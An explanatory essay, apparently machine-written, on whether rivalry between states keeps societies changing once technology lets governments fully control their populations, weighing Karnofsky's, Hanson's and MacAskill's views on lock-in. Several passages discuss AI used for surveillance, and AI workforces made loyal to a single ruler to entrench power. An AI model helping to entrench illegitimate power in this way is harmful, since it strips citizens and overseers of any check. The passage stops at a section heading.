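# Does competition between states keep the world dynamic even when each government fully controls its own society?

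## Why outside rivals might matter when a government controls everything at home

Political orders have so far been temporary. Rulers die, children grow up with different views from their parents, plots go undetected, harvests fail, and eventually a new ruler or creed takes over. Some writers on the long-term future argue that technology could one day let a government remove every internal cause of change. They disagree about whether the world would then settle into a permanent shape or competition between states would keep it changing, since a government with full control at home may still have enemies abroad.

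A ruler who does not age, faces no prospect of revolt and can undo any unwanted change in society can still be threatened by armed neighbours. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, gives the example of Stalin. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind to a computer in the 1950s, he could have lived on indefinitely and staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, who would be unlikely to overthrow him. MacAskill writes that such a regime could persist forever "absent external interference", but foreign armies could still interfere.

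The debate's vocabulary comes largely from Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (November 2021), he uses *lock-in* for a situation in which key things about a society, such as who is in power or which religions and ideologies dominate, stay fixed indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. *Dynamism* means that such things change over decades, centuries or millennia. Karnofsky finds lock-in frightening by default, though he allows that some kinds, such as permanent protection of human rights, could be good.

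*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, instead defines lock-in by predictability. A feature of the future becomes locked in when serious uncertainty about its long-run form gives way to a much smaller set of likely outcomes. If states conquered one another for a million years, but anyone could foresee what sort of state would prevail, that world would be dynamic under Karnofsky's definition but partly locked in under this one. Karnofsky's definition is more natural for asking whether rivalry keeps the world dynamic.

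### What has kept societies changing from within

Many emperors and dictators would have liked to keep things as they were. Karnofsky gives five reasons why they could not, and thinks technology could weaken all five.

Aging and death are the most obvious source of change under a government that controls everything at home. Power eventually has to pass to an heir or an ally, and a lot changes in the handover. Medicine might end aging, but Karnofsky's main example of how it could end is *digital people*. His earlier piece *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Intro)* describes them as hypothetical computer simulations of particular people living in virtual environments. They or their owners could copy them, run them faster than a human brain, or return them to an earlier state, and they would not have to grow old.

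It is unclear how much difference an end to death would make. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman report the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg in which abolishing aging would have kept the average dictator in power only about four years longer. Both could be right, because most dictators presumably lose power in some other way before old age ends their rule. An ageless dictator would still need protection from those other threats.

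Population turnover changes a society more slowly, as each generation replaces the last and brings its own values. Karnofsky expects this replacement to shrink or stop if people no longer die and the economy is productive enough to fill the available space quickly. MacAskill adds that continued deaths might make no difference, because people could choose the preferences of their successors, most of whom would probably be AI systems. A dictator who had designed the population to approve of the regime would have little need to watch people.

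Karnofsky uses "chaos" to mean that a government officially in charge of a country can see and control only a little of what happens there. Better surveillance would change that, and in a society of digital people, whoever ran the server could monitor everything. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider rebellion. A coup usually needs soldiers or police to join it or stand aside, so a regime that had replaced them with loyal machines could not be overthrown that way. They also think a regime could afford one AI watcher for every citizen, because hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour in 2022 and they expected the price to fall a long way.

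Natural events, such as droughts or shortages, are the easiest threats to imagine eliminating. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate that the risk of a natural disaster destroying humanity or permanently ending civilisation is about 1 in 10,000 per century. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole planet mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks the sun, and a society of machines with nuclear power could survive that.

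Karnofsky's last item is the search for improvement. Most governments today do not want to freeze their societies, because their leaders answer to people whose lives they are trying to improve. As technology left less to improve and made control easier, some government might decide that it liked things as they were. The extreme case is *technological maturity*, the hypothetical point at which all important technologies have been discovered. There would then be no new inventions to upset old values, as the printing press did when it helped Protestantism spread.

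### The assumption of full internal control

*Full internal control* is the assumption that a government can prevent any change at home that it does not want. No state has ever come close to such control, but two technical ideas make it conceivable.

One is digital error correction, in which a computer stores several copies of a record, compares them, and overwrites any copy that disagrees with the majority. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of corruption between checks, a majority will be corrupted about 3 times in 10,000 with three copies, and about once in 100,000 with five. These odds depend on the copies failing independently. A meteor that hits a building destroys every copy inside it, so a careful government would also keep copies in many places. In a digital society, the stored record could include the citizens. Karnofsky imagines a virtual environment that resets itself,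 including the people in it, whenever something important is about to change, such as who rules or which religion is dominant.

Good records do not make officials obey them, but a government with *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) could replace its officials with systems built to pursue its goals. AGI is AI that can do essentially all the work people do, at least as well and as cheaply. The government could reset these systems often to a state it had already tested, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and run an unaltered original to decide hard cases. MacAskill compares consulting the original to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

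This second idea is weaker. It assumes that someone has worked out how to give AI systems the intended goals, and the goals of a system that keeps learning might change even if its memory stays intact. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call their case about storing information solid and their case about stable goals somewhat less certain, though they think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate nearly all the internal drift it wanted to. As a last resort, it could forbid new philosophy or halt technological progress altogether. That may be safe for a government with no rivals, but it makes much less sense for one whose neighbours keep inventing weapons.

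A government with full control at home might also choose not to freeze its society. Karnofsky responds that an open society has repeated chances to become closed, whereas a few years of being closed could be enough to keep it that way indefinitely. If the chance of closing stayed at 1 in 1,000 per year, about 37% of open societies would still be open after a thousand years, and fewer than 1 in 20,000 after ten thousand. If the yearly chance kept falling, many might stay open for good. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Karnofsky put the chance of lock-in once AI has transformed the world at "a quarter, a third, a half", but said he was making up the numbers.

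### The argument from outside attack

Karnofsky treats competition between societies separately from the other five sources of change, as the one that technology seems least likely to remove. His reasoning takes only a few sentences and can be set out in steps:

1. Complete control at home does not stop another state from attacking.
2. Technology does not obviously remove the possibility of attack, as it might remove aging or famine, because rival governments would have advanced technology too.
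3. Where attack is possible, governments negotiate with that possibility in the background, so a threat can extract concessions without a war.
4. Therefore societies keep changing, even if every one of them has full internal control.

Few people dispute that a state with full control at home can still be attacked from outside. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, published in July 2021, Karnofsky acknowledged that outsiders could still destroy, hack or alter the server running a frozen society. But he added that the server might by then be light-years from anyone who wanted to do so.

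The claim about technology is more open to dispute, and Karnofsky goes no further than "not obviously". He says rivalry might or might not last, since one state could win outright, the great powers could agree to divide up the galaxy, or defence could become much easier than attack.

Even if states can attack each other, their societies may not keep changing. Two states could threaten each other for a thousand years while neither altered its rulers or its creed. Each might settle on a fixed defence and drill the same way every year. For rivalry to keep societies changing, some attacks have to succeed, or the threats have to keep shifting so that old defences stop working. Karnofsky claims only that competition *could* cause sustained instability.

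### Three things that might change

"Societies keep changing" can mean that different states exist, that the same states work differently, or that their rulers want different things. *AGI and Lock-in* gives examples of foreign interference that include all three kinds of change.

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before Germany lost the Second World War, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies overran it. Both defeats changed which states existed. When such changes happen because some kinds of state lose and others spread, the process is called *selection*. It doesn't require the losing government's cooperation, so it can happen even to a government that has complete control at home until it falls.

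Japan had almost completely given up guns during its long isolation, but its government took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853, presumably because it feared better-armed foreigners. This is *adaptation under threat*, in which a state changes itself to avoid defeat or a worse bargain. A government with full internal control could also adapt this way, perhaps faster than any real government has. It could choose exactly what to change, for example by adopting new weapons and factories while leaving the official religion alone.

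Caplan argues that party members in the late Soviet Union lost faith in their own system without being threatened, because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. This is the kind of change that full internal control would seem best able to block, since a ruler could keep such comparisons from officials, or restore the officials to the state they were in before they started to doubt. Changing the regime's values would then take something stronger, such as a ruler's own change of mind or a peace treaty that gave a rival the power to alter the regime's goals.

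These changes can happen separately. A state might conquer a neighbour that shares its ideology, which would change borders without changing values. The world's dominant values might also shift without any ruler changing their mind, because the rulers who held the old values lost their wars. Karnofsky defines lock-in in terms of who rules and which ideologies dominate, so a world where governments endlessly rebuilt their armies and economies but nothing else changed would still be mostly locked in.

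### How the debate arose

The idea that rivalry restrains rulers dates back at least to Immanuel Kant, who wrote in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784) that no state could neglect its internal cultural development without losing power and influence among the others. Two years later he wrote that "the danger of war is still today the sole thing that moderates despotism". He reasoned that a mighty state needs wealth, and that nobody undertakes the enterprises that produce wealth without some freedom. Bo Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, argues that this is part of why Kant distrusted a single world state, whose ruler would face no outside pressure to leave people free. Kant did not think the pressure would last forever, because he expected the misery of war to drive states into a league. His argument also depends on states needing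 free commerce, which a government served by obedient machines might not need, so it does not automatically apply to a government with full internal control.

The modern exchange began in July 2021, when Karnofsky suggested that whoever controlled the environments of digital people might hold power for billions of years. On 27 July the economist Robin Hanson replied in *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* that Karnofsky had ignored competition, because a regime that sacrificed a lot for such control would lose to others that did not. In the comments Karnofsky answered that locking in some things might take few resources, and that a few coordinated governments or a moderate advantage for defence might be enough to protect them. Hanson wanted an argument that a world government or very easy defence was actually likely, and thought it mattered little whether the society was digital. Karnofsky replied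 more fully in November, in a post on one of what he saw as the two weakest points in his series of essays.

Hanson expects competition to wear down locked-in regimes, but he still worries about lock-in under a government of the whole civilisation, or where defence takes so few resources that a local regime can ignore outsiders. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mostly set the question aside by assuming an institution that already dominates everyone else, and ask whether anything could then dislodge it. MacAskill counts competition from outsiders among the sources of disruption that could end, either because one group gains global hegemony or because defences become strong enough to hold a balance of power in place indefinitely. Karnofsky leaves open whether competition will last. He also suggests that rivalry might go on forever and still have a predictable result, a galaxy populated mostly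 by whichever beings work hardest and fight best, which fits neither lock-in nor open-ended change very well.

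## The case that rivalry punishes states that freeze their societies

Hanson's objection to Karnofsky starts with how governments fall. In *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, he writes that a rebellion succeeds when people who together hold enough of the local military power coordinate. A government that wants to rule out rebellion therefore has to stop people from finding out who else would join one. It can take over schools and news media, hide spies in the population, and house people so close together that someone always overhears and a policeman is always near. It has to apply these measures even more intensively to the officials who run the system.

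Under full internal control, these measures work, but Hanson argues that they have a *cost of control*, which is the economic and military strength that a government gives up to keep its society fixed. Part of this loss is easy to see, since a spy who listens to neighbours all day isn't growing food or building tanks. Another part comes from conversations that no longer happen. Engineers who might discuss a faulty turbine might also discuss the ruler, and it is hard to prevent talk about the ruler without losing some of the talk about turbines.

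Guarding against disloyal security forces weakens a state. An able general is also well placed to mount a coup, so dictators have usually preferred loyal subordinates to capable ones. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) describes the result as a state that governs badly and can't handle crises.

Contact with foreigners also makes a population harder to control, because people can escape, coordinate with each other through outsiders, or learn that life is better elsewhere. Closing the border would help with this, but it would also cut the country off from trade and foreign inventions. Hanson thinks that growing travel and trade have made these problems worse over the last few centuries, while cheap microphones and better management of large organisations have made control easier. He doesn't say which effect is larger.

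Hanson is much more definite about Karnofsky's virtual environment that resets itself. His book *The Age of Em* describes an economy of "ems", digital people made by copying human brains, who do nearly all the work, including building and powering the computers they run on. Most of them have to work most of the time to pay for their own existence. A world of ems who did nothing useful would need someone to pay for it, and worlds of working ems would outcompete whoever paid. If the ems do work, a reset destroys what they have learned. Replacing today's workers with copies from generations ago would be "crazy expensive", because the old copies would know only the old equipment and the old ways of organising work. Hanson accepts that a regime could cheaply prevent changes to things that hardly affect productivity, such as the colour of the virtual wallpaper.

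### How weaker states disappear or change

Suppose there are twenty states of equal size, and ten have frozen their societies. Control slows the growth of those ten, and after some decades they have fewer and worse weapons than the other ten. In the wars and crises that follow, some of the frozen states lose part or all of their territory, and the winners set up their own institutions there. This selection leaves fewer frozen states, and those that remain face stronger rivals.

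A government that has frozen its society might change course after seeing rivalry punish other states that did the same. The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz gave the standard account of why in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No higher authority protects states, so each has to protect itself, and one that does so less effectively than others puts itself in danger. Fear of that danger leads states to copy whatever made the most successful state strong. After Prussia beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, Japan and the other major powers of continental Europe copied its military staff system. Britain and the United States did not, which Waltz explained by their distance from the immediate competition.

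A frozen state cannot easily imitate a rival whose strength comes from free discussion, which the regime forbids. The government can lift some of its controls, which would let part of the society change again, or keep them and fall further behind. It may also find a way to copy its rival's weapons without changing its own official beliefs, which would make the argument that rivalry punishes frozen states much weaker.

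Waltz relied much more on imitation than on selection. He observed that many firms die but few states do, and said he would bet on a list of states, the Soviet Union among them, to outlast a list of companies that included Ford and IBM. The Soviet Union broke up twelve years later, and both companies are still in business. But he was right that states seldom disappear, which limits how much selection can do.

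### What selection needs

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution*, Darwin's original account of natural selection requires organisms to differ in their ability to survive and reproduce, and offspring to resemble their parents in the traits responsible. Among states, the resemblance comes from a conqueror making a new province work like its old ones. Full internal control would help with this, because a government that can decide how its own society works can also remake the places it conquers.

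Variety is harder to count on. If every state froze its society and was weakened equally, none would gain on the others, so rivalry would punish none of them. Hanson has since come to worry about a loss of variety, though among cultures rather than governments. In a passage quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he writes that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, and then to a single elite culture that spans the world. He adds that "cultures hardly ever die anymore".

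For rivalry to punish stagnation, differences in strength must also affect which states survive. A well-run state can vanish because it lies between two hostile powers, each afraid the other will take it first, while a badly run one can last for centuries if mountains or a strong ally protect it. The more survival depends on geography and alliances, the less a government loses by accepting a slower economy.

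Finally, defeats have to be frequent enough to keep the world dynamic. Fazal notes in *State Death* that nearly half the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist. That averages about one state in 300 each year over the roughly 190 years before the book appeared, but violent takeovers have been rare since 1945. Fazal credits a US-backed norm against conquest, and warns that such takeovers could become common again if American power or preferences changed.

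Douglas Lemke's more recent research also covers groups that hold territory without foreign recognition, such as Somaliland. According to a review from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), his evidence fits the view that defeat makes a state more likely to die, while conflict often strengthens states. So war can drive selection even when both sides survive most wars. Since 1945, though, conquest has removed so few states that most of the pressure on governments must have come from other sources, such as imitation and bargaining under threat.

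### When only two or three powers remain

Competition selects for open states reliably only over many contests. Suppose an open state beats a frozen one in 60% of wars. If a hundred such pairs fight, the open states will win about sixty times. But if the world has only two powers, one open and one frozen, and they fight once to the finish, the frozen one has a 40% chance of winning and being left with no competitors.

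The first of Hanson's two exceptions is a government that covers the whole civilisation. It can sacrifice almost any amount of efficiency for control, because no rival exists to take advantage of the waste. An open state that won the final war would also have no rivals, and could freeze its society later. Hanson considers a single government more likely in a world of ems, since he expects most of them to crowd into one or a few big cities.

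A small number of powers could also all freeze their societies at the same time. If each had an even chance of freezing and chose independently, two powers would both freeze one time in four, while ten would all freeze about one time in a thousand. Real governments watch one another, which could push the odds either way. Two rulers who both want a quiet life might each slow down on seeing the other do it, but ten rulers would find that arrangement much harder to keep.

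Imitation depends less than selection on having many states, because a state can learn from a single dangerous rival. Waltz thought a world with two great powers was the most stable, partly because each knows whom to watch and relies more on its own efforts than on allies. But if the only rival has also frozen its society, there may be nothing new to copy.

### How quickly a gap opens

The force of Hanson's argument depends on how much control slows growth. If two economies start at the same size and one grows at 3% a year while the other, slowed by control, grows at 2%, the first will be twice as large as the second after about 71 years (log 2 / log(1.03/1.02)). If control slowed growth by less, this would take much longer.

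| Growth of the controlled economy | Years until its rival is twice as large | Size of its rival after 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 71 | 2.7 times its own |
| 2.5% | 142 | 1.6 times |
| 2.9% | 714 | 1.1 times |
| 3% (control costs nothing) | never | equal |

A state can survive being half as large as its rival. If the rival spends 5% of its output on its forces, the smaller state can match it by spending 10%, and a government with full control at home can impose that without worrying about complaints. But if two states start out equal and one grows a percentage point faster each year, it will be about seven times as large after two centuries. The slower-growing state would then have to spend 35% of its output to match a rival spending 5%.

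Hanson's second exception, a large local advantage for defence, lengthens the wait in the same way. If an attacker had to outspend a defender ten to one, and both spent the same share of output, the state growing at 2% would be safe for about 236 years. If it grew only 0.1 points slower than its rival, it would be safe for about 2,400 years, though other conditions would probably change in that time.

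These figures assume that control slows growth. Control might instead take a fixed share of output. A government that employed a twentieth of its workforce to monitor the population, but otherwise kept pace with its rivals in research, would remain about 5% poorer than they were. Such a state could last unless competition was so close that a 5% difference decided wars. A state that grows more slowly can also borrow inventions from a faster one, which should narrow the gap if it lets in enough foreign knowledge.

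Growth also cannot continue indefinitely. An economy that grew at 3% for a thousand years would end up about seven trillion times its original size. Once growth stops, the gap between open and controlled states stops widening. If control slowed annual growth from 3% to 2%, the open state's economy would be more than 17,000 times as large as the controlled state's after a thousand years. If control slowed growth only to 2.9%, the open state's economy would be 2.6 times as large, and a frozen state with good defences might survive that gap permanently.

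### Karnofsky's reply and Hanson's answer

In the comments on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, Karnofsky suggested that states might be able to lock in some features of their societies with little loss of competitiveness. He based this partly on history. Modern regimes have differed widely in ideology, respect for human rights and the well-being of their citizens, yet have remained economically and militarily competitive with each other. As technological maturity approaches, it might become even easier to enforce an ideology or a hierarchy and stay competitive. The features that states can freeze with little competitive loss could include ones that matter enormously to the people living under them.

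The historical half of this reply is weaker than it looks. A state that stays within range of its rivals for a few decades could have a small disadvantage or none, since even a half-point gap in annual growth takes 142 years to compound to a twofold difference. Many of the regimes in question also reorganised their economies and armies repeatedly to keep up, so they weren't frozen. The record does show that very different ideologies can each sustain a formidable state for a while, so rivalry does not quickly force every government to adopt the same model.

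Karnofsky also called the full reset an extreme case. A government could reset everyone's mind but keep specific kinds of information, such as the results of research and development. That would reduce the disadvantage, though probably not eliminate it. Hanson was concerned with how well workers fit their equipment, their organisations and their relations with outsiders, and much of the knowledge behind that fit would disappear with their memories. Engineers would not remember making the saved discoveries and would need time to learn how to use them. Retraining would matter less if technology had nearly stopped changing, but Hanson expects practices and organisations to keep changing even then.

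Hanson still thought digital life was irrelevant, since lock-in would depend on one of his two exceptions whether or not people were digital. Karnofsky said he did not understand this argument. If there were a world government, a few closely coordinated governments, or easily defended space settlements, he would worry far more about lock-in with digital resets available than with today's technology.

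Both points seem right, because they concern different threats to a regime. Resets would protect it from its own population, while a world government or strong defences would protect it from foreigners. A society would need both kinds of protection to last for billions of years. Hanson is right that better tools for internal control do not make protection from foreigners more likely. But if a regime did gain that protection, it would matter very much whether its rulers still grew old and died.

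Another commenter raised a problem for Hanson's side that neither of them settled. A server's owner could copy whichever em was most productive and least fussy, leaving other ems with no bargaining power. The commenter thought war between owners was the only hope of ending such a system, and asked whether Hanson believed that liberal owners, who let their workers be creative, would fight best. Someone, probably Hanson, replied that ems who disliked the terms could move to another server, as tenants can leave a landlord. But they could move only if the owner let them. Hanson's argument depends on control being a handicap. It has been one partly because human workers have to talk and experiment to do good work, and they sometimes use the opportunity to plot. If perfectly obedient minds could invent just as well, control would no longer be a handicap in competition and might even be an advantage.

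### Whether AI is making control cheaper

Costs have fallen most obviously in surveillance. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of AI systems that enable authoritarian practices, describes "a dramatic reduction in the cost and labor" of watching people at scale. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) notes that ordinary language models can already classify text, map social networks and write code, all of which are components of working state systems. Russia's Oculus, for example, automatically detects banned text and helps officials monitor people who share it. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) cites research finding that eleven African governments had together spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance. Nigeria's share was over $470 million, or roughly two dollars per Nigerian, which would pay for only a tiny network of informants.

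Even cheap surveillance makes mistakes that burden the government. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) imagine a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will catch most of the ten and also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The government can ignore the alarms and waste the money it spent on the system, or pursue them, using up police time and making new enemies. Raising the threshold for an alarm lets more real opponents through. They think no amount of computing power will remove this trade-off, because dissidents are rare, people learn to avoid whatever the system looks for, and officials distort the data they report.

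Some trade-off will remain, but it could become very small. A second, independent check of the same accuracy would cut the 10,000 false alarms to about 100, and an AI system could do the checking. The errors may not be independent, though, if people deliberately hide the same signals from both checks. In 2021 Hanson thought that people could easily evade any AI below human level by talking indirectly. That part of his argument is now weaker, because today's language models are much better at following hints and allusions.

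Repression may also degrade the data that AI learns from. An abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reports an experiment with Chinese censorship data, in which AI censors were less accurate where past censorship and repression had been greater. Frightened people reveal less about what they think. The loss of accuracy was larger in times of crisis, and extra data did not easily fix it.

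A government's opponents can use AI too. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that AI helps activists organise and makes corruption harder to hide. A government with full control could deny its citizens these tools, but it would lose the work they could have done with them.

Of the burdens Hanson describes, policing the police is the one AI might change most. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, expects autocrats to use AI to root out officials who delay orders, leak or refuse to cooperate. China's Zero Trust system, as Gunitsky describes it, compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. But local governments began to roll it back in 2019, under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

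A ruler could avoid that problem by replacing the bureaucrats with AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone. Gunitsky, who developed the argument with the security expert Bruce Schneier, replies that for the foreseeable future such systems will need engineers, whose work is too technical for a ruler to judge. When IT specialists began leaving Russia in 2022, the government tried to keep them by offering subsidised mortgages and deferments from conscription, and by exempting their firms from taxes. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI’s Last-Mile Problem*, argues that a government that can see dissent still needs people to suppress it, and those people can shirk or defect. Both objections weaken if machines eventually maintain the systems and suppress dissent, as full internal control assumes.

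Renting AI from abroad creates a different weakness that a frozen regime could not fix by watching its own people. Most autocracies can't build the most advanced systems themselves. In June 2026, Gunitsky reports, an American export-control order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut both models off for every customer until the end of the month. A regime that depended on such a model to run its police would have given a foreign government a way to disable its police.

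The effect on innovation is less clear. Gomes (2026) built a mathematical model of a government that invests in digital surveillance to stay in power. In the model, a deeply autocratic regime can coexist with rapid progress in AI when surveillance is effective, but deeper autocracy goes with declining technology, output and welfare when surveillance is ineffective. Prosperity and tight control are therefore compatible under the model's assumptions, but the model can't establish which case a real country is in.

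Research that MIT News reported in 2023 found that China's AI tools for political control were not necessarily crowding out other high-tech innovation. Martin Beraja, an economist who worked on the study, said that technologies that both generate growth and help with repression can be very useful to authoritarian regimes. MIT News also mentioned a large body of evidence that democratic institutions produce faster growth over time. Neither finding shows how much a state would lose by freezing its society, because China's government has spent decades trying to transform its economy, and a ruler who wanted nothing to change would have to give up much more.

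## The case that rivalry could end for good

A frozen state suffers for its rigidity only while some other state can outgrow it and then attack or threaten it. Karnofsky, Finnveden and his co-authors, and MacAskill all doubt that such rivals will always exist. They treat rivalry as something that has existed throughout recorded history but that particular events could end.

Karnofsky thinks rivalry between states could end in three ways. One power could develop advanced AI a few months before the others and dominate them. The major powers could divide up the galaxy under a treaty that they might be able to enforce. Or defence could become much easier than attack once people had settled space.

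He adds that weaker versions could together prevent attacks. Suppose a state would gain 100 units of wealth from a successful attack and lose 40 from a failed one. With even odds, it would gain 30 on average by attacking. Better defences that cut the odds of success to 30% would reduce the average gain to 2. If other powers also promised to impose a penalty of 10 on any aggressor, the state would expect to lose 8, whereas at the original odds it would still expect to gain 20. Such a peace is easier to reach than one that rests on perfect defences or an unbreakable treaty, but it is less stable because states would again gain from attacking if either part failed.

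*AGI and Lock-in* points out that a world government has only recently become technically feasible, so the fact that no state has ever ruled the whole world is weak evidence that none will. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi describes two ways to read history. The largest political units have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to superpowers, and someone who extends that trend will predict a world government, while someone who considers only that competition has never stopped will predict more competition.

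### The argument from time

Even if rivalry is very unlikely to end in any particular year, it could still be likely to end over a long enough period. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a society with some fixed chance of entering a stable state each year should be expected to end up in one eventually. This is the same arithmetic as for an open society that might close, applied to the whole world.

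If a permanent peace or hegemony has the same chance *p* of beginning each year, the probability that one has begun within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*. With a yearly chance of 0.1%, this is about 63% after 1,000 years and 95% after 3,000. With a yearly chance of 0.01%, reaching those probabilities would take about 10,000 and 30,000 years, which is still very short compared with the billion years or more for which Earth should remain habitable.

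Nobody knows the yearly chance that rivalry will end for good, and it might not stay fixed. It could fall, for example, if settlers spread so far in so many directions that no government could ever reach them all. If the chance started at 0.1% and halved every century, the total probability would never exceed about 18%.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman answer that if many stable states seem possible now and later become permanently very unlikely, something about the world must already have stabilised. They count the permanent loss of any chance of global coordination as a lock-in event. That is reasonable under their definition, but it doesn't support the case that rivalry will end. A world certain to have many competing powers forever would be fixed in that one respect, but its rulers and creeds could keep changing.

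### When peace or hegemony can break down

The argument from time also assumes that a lasting peace or hegemony never ends. Suppose instead that such an order starts with yearly probability *a* when there isn't one, and breaks down with yearly probability *b* when there is. In the long run, starts and breakdowns must balance, so the world spends a share *a* / (*a* + *b*) of its time under such an order. If *a* is 0.1% and *b* is 0.01%, each spell of rivalry lasts 1,000 years on average and each order lasts 10,000, so the share is about 91%.

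| Yearly chance of breakdown | Average life of an order | Long-run share of time under such orders, if the yearly chance of one starting is 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 100 years | 9% |
| 1 in 300 | 300 years | 23% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 50% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 91% |
| none | unlimited | 100% |

The world could spend most of its time under such orders without lock-in. In the 91% case, a full cycle of rivalry and order takes about 11,000 years, so roughly ninety orders would rise and fall in a million years, and each could have different rulers and values. For a single order to have a 95% chance of lasting a million years, its yearly chance of breaking down would have to be about 1 in 20 million. Assadi makes the similar point that a world government that lasted a million years and then split into competing states would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth has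 left.

Historical empires have broken down far more often than that. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) found that their lifetimes fit an exponential distribution with a typical time-scale of 300 years, which means that an empire of any age had about a 1 in 300 chance of ending each year. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found that the risk for premodern states instead rose over their first 200 years and then levelled off, which allowed some to survive for millennia.

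Unlike most of those states, a world government would have no neighbours who could invade it. But a lack of strong neighbours may not have helped empires much. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer model of farming societies in the Old World in which 30% of states collapse from within and other states annex the rest. The model's largest empires have few rivals that could invade them, yet they don't last as long as that would suggest, because all of them collapse from within. States in the model collapse this way when the elite outgrows the positions available to it.

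Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, also attribute an empire's decline to an internal cause. They fitted one curve to the territory of fourteen empires, on the theory that the burden of administration grows exponentially until it outweighs the gains from expansion. For Britain, the fitted burden grew by about 7% a year, and the staff of the Colonial Service grew by 5–7% a year in the first half of the twentieth century.

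That match is suggestive, but the curve is weak evidence about whether an empire could last. Its equation makes every empire shrink eventually, so it can't describe a permanent one. It also fits Nazi Germany, which fell because the Allies defeated it, so a good fit can't show that administration caused an empire's decline. And the researchers smoothed out some sudden losses as probable quirks of record-keeping, including Portugal's loss of 90% of its territory between 1820 and 1822, which was real because Brazil had become independent.

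A better reason for caution about all this evidence is that surplus elites and unmanageable bureaucracies are internal problems, which a government with full internal control could, by assumption, prevent. Its yearly risk of breakdown should therefore be much lower than 1 in 300, though it is hard to say how much lower because some risks would remain. A ruler could decide to give up power, or the parties to a treaty could quarrel over what it meant.

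### Lock-in escape velocity

The risk of breakdown could also fall as an order ages. In his Forethought essay of August 2025, MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably hold on to power for ten years. They use those ten years to secure the next twenty, then those twenty to secure another forty, and so on indefinitely. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. The leaders don't need to start with the means to rule permanently or a plan to do so.

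Doubling the length of each successive period greatly improves the leaders' chance of staying in power for a long time. Suppose they have a 5% chance of losing power in each period, regardless of its length. They would have a 60% chance of surviving ten periods, which add up to 10,230 years, and a 25% chance of surviving 27 periods, or more than 1.3 billion years. If they instead faced the same 5% risk every ten years, their chance of lasting even 2,000 years would be less than 1 in 20,000. To have a good chance of ruling forever, they would also need the risk per period to shrink. If it halved each time, from 5% to 2.5% and so on, they would have about a 90% chance of never losing power.

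*AGI and Lock-in* gives reasons why gradual lock-in would be easier than locking everything in at once. A dominant government could spread the cost over many decades and learn to build more stable AI systems along the way. It could also make society stable in other respects while it spent hundreds of years deciding on its values.

Leaders might take the first steps just to protect themselves. If AI made research and politics run many times faster, a human ruler could see centuries' worth of wars and upheavals in one lifetime. Surviving that would require institutions much more stable than any that exist now. Once a government had built them, making them last ten or a hundred times longer might take little extra effort.

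It is less clear why ten years in power should lead to another twenty. Rulers have always used power to keep power, and nearly all of them have eventually lost it. Scheffer and colleagues found that premodern states' risk of ending rose over their first two centuries and then stayed level, whereas it should have fallen with age if escape velocity had been common. MacAskill's case therefore depends on AI changing this pattern, which it might do by making some gains in security permanent. A king has to win over new generals when the old ones retire, but a government that replaced its generals with reliably loyal machines would not face that problem again.

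MacAskill's example also starts with a world government already in place, so it better explains how a hegemony could become permanent than how rivalry would end. While rivals remain, a government that spends ten years securing itself at home may fall behind a neighbour that spends those years building a better army.

But rivals might start the process together. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, a post from October 2025, MacAskill suggests that the country leading in AI could invite every other country to a one-month constitutional convention. The delegates might agree on a constitution for one year, then renegotiate it, taking as long as they needed to reach a lasting settlement. He presents this as a benign version of escape velocity, in which a little time to reflect leads people to take more.

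A commenter replied that a series of ever longer constitutions is also a gradual slide into lock-in. The commenter added that a government entrenching itself wants the same thing in every period, while people who are deliberating may change their minds. The benign version, in which the powers keep deliberating, is therefore less certain to continue, since any renewal could fail if one power decided it would do better alone.

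### Hanson's objections to permanent control

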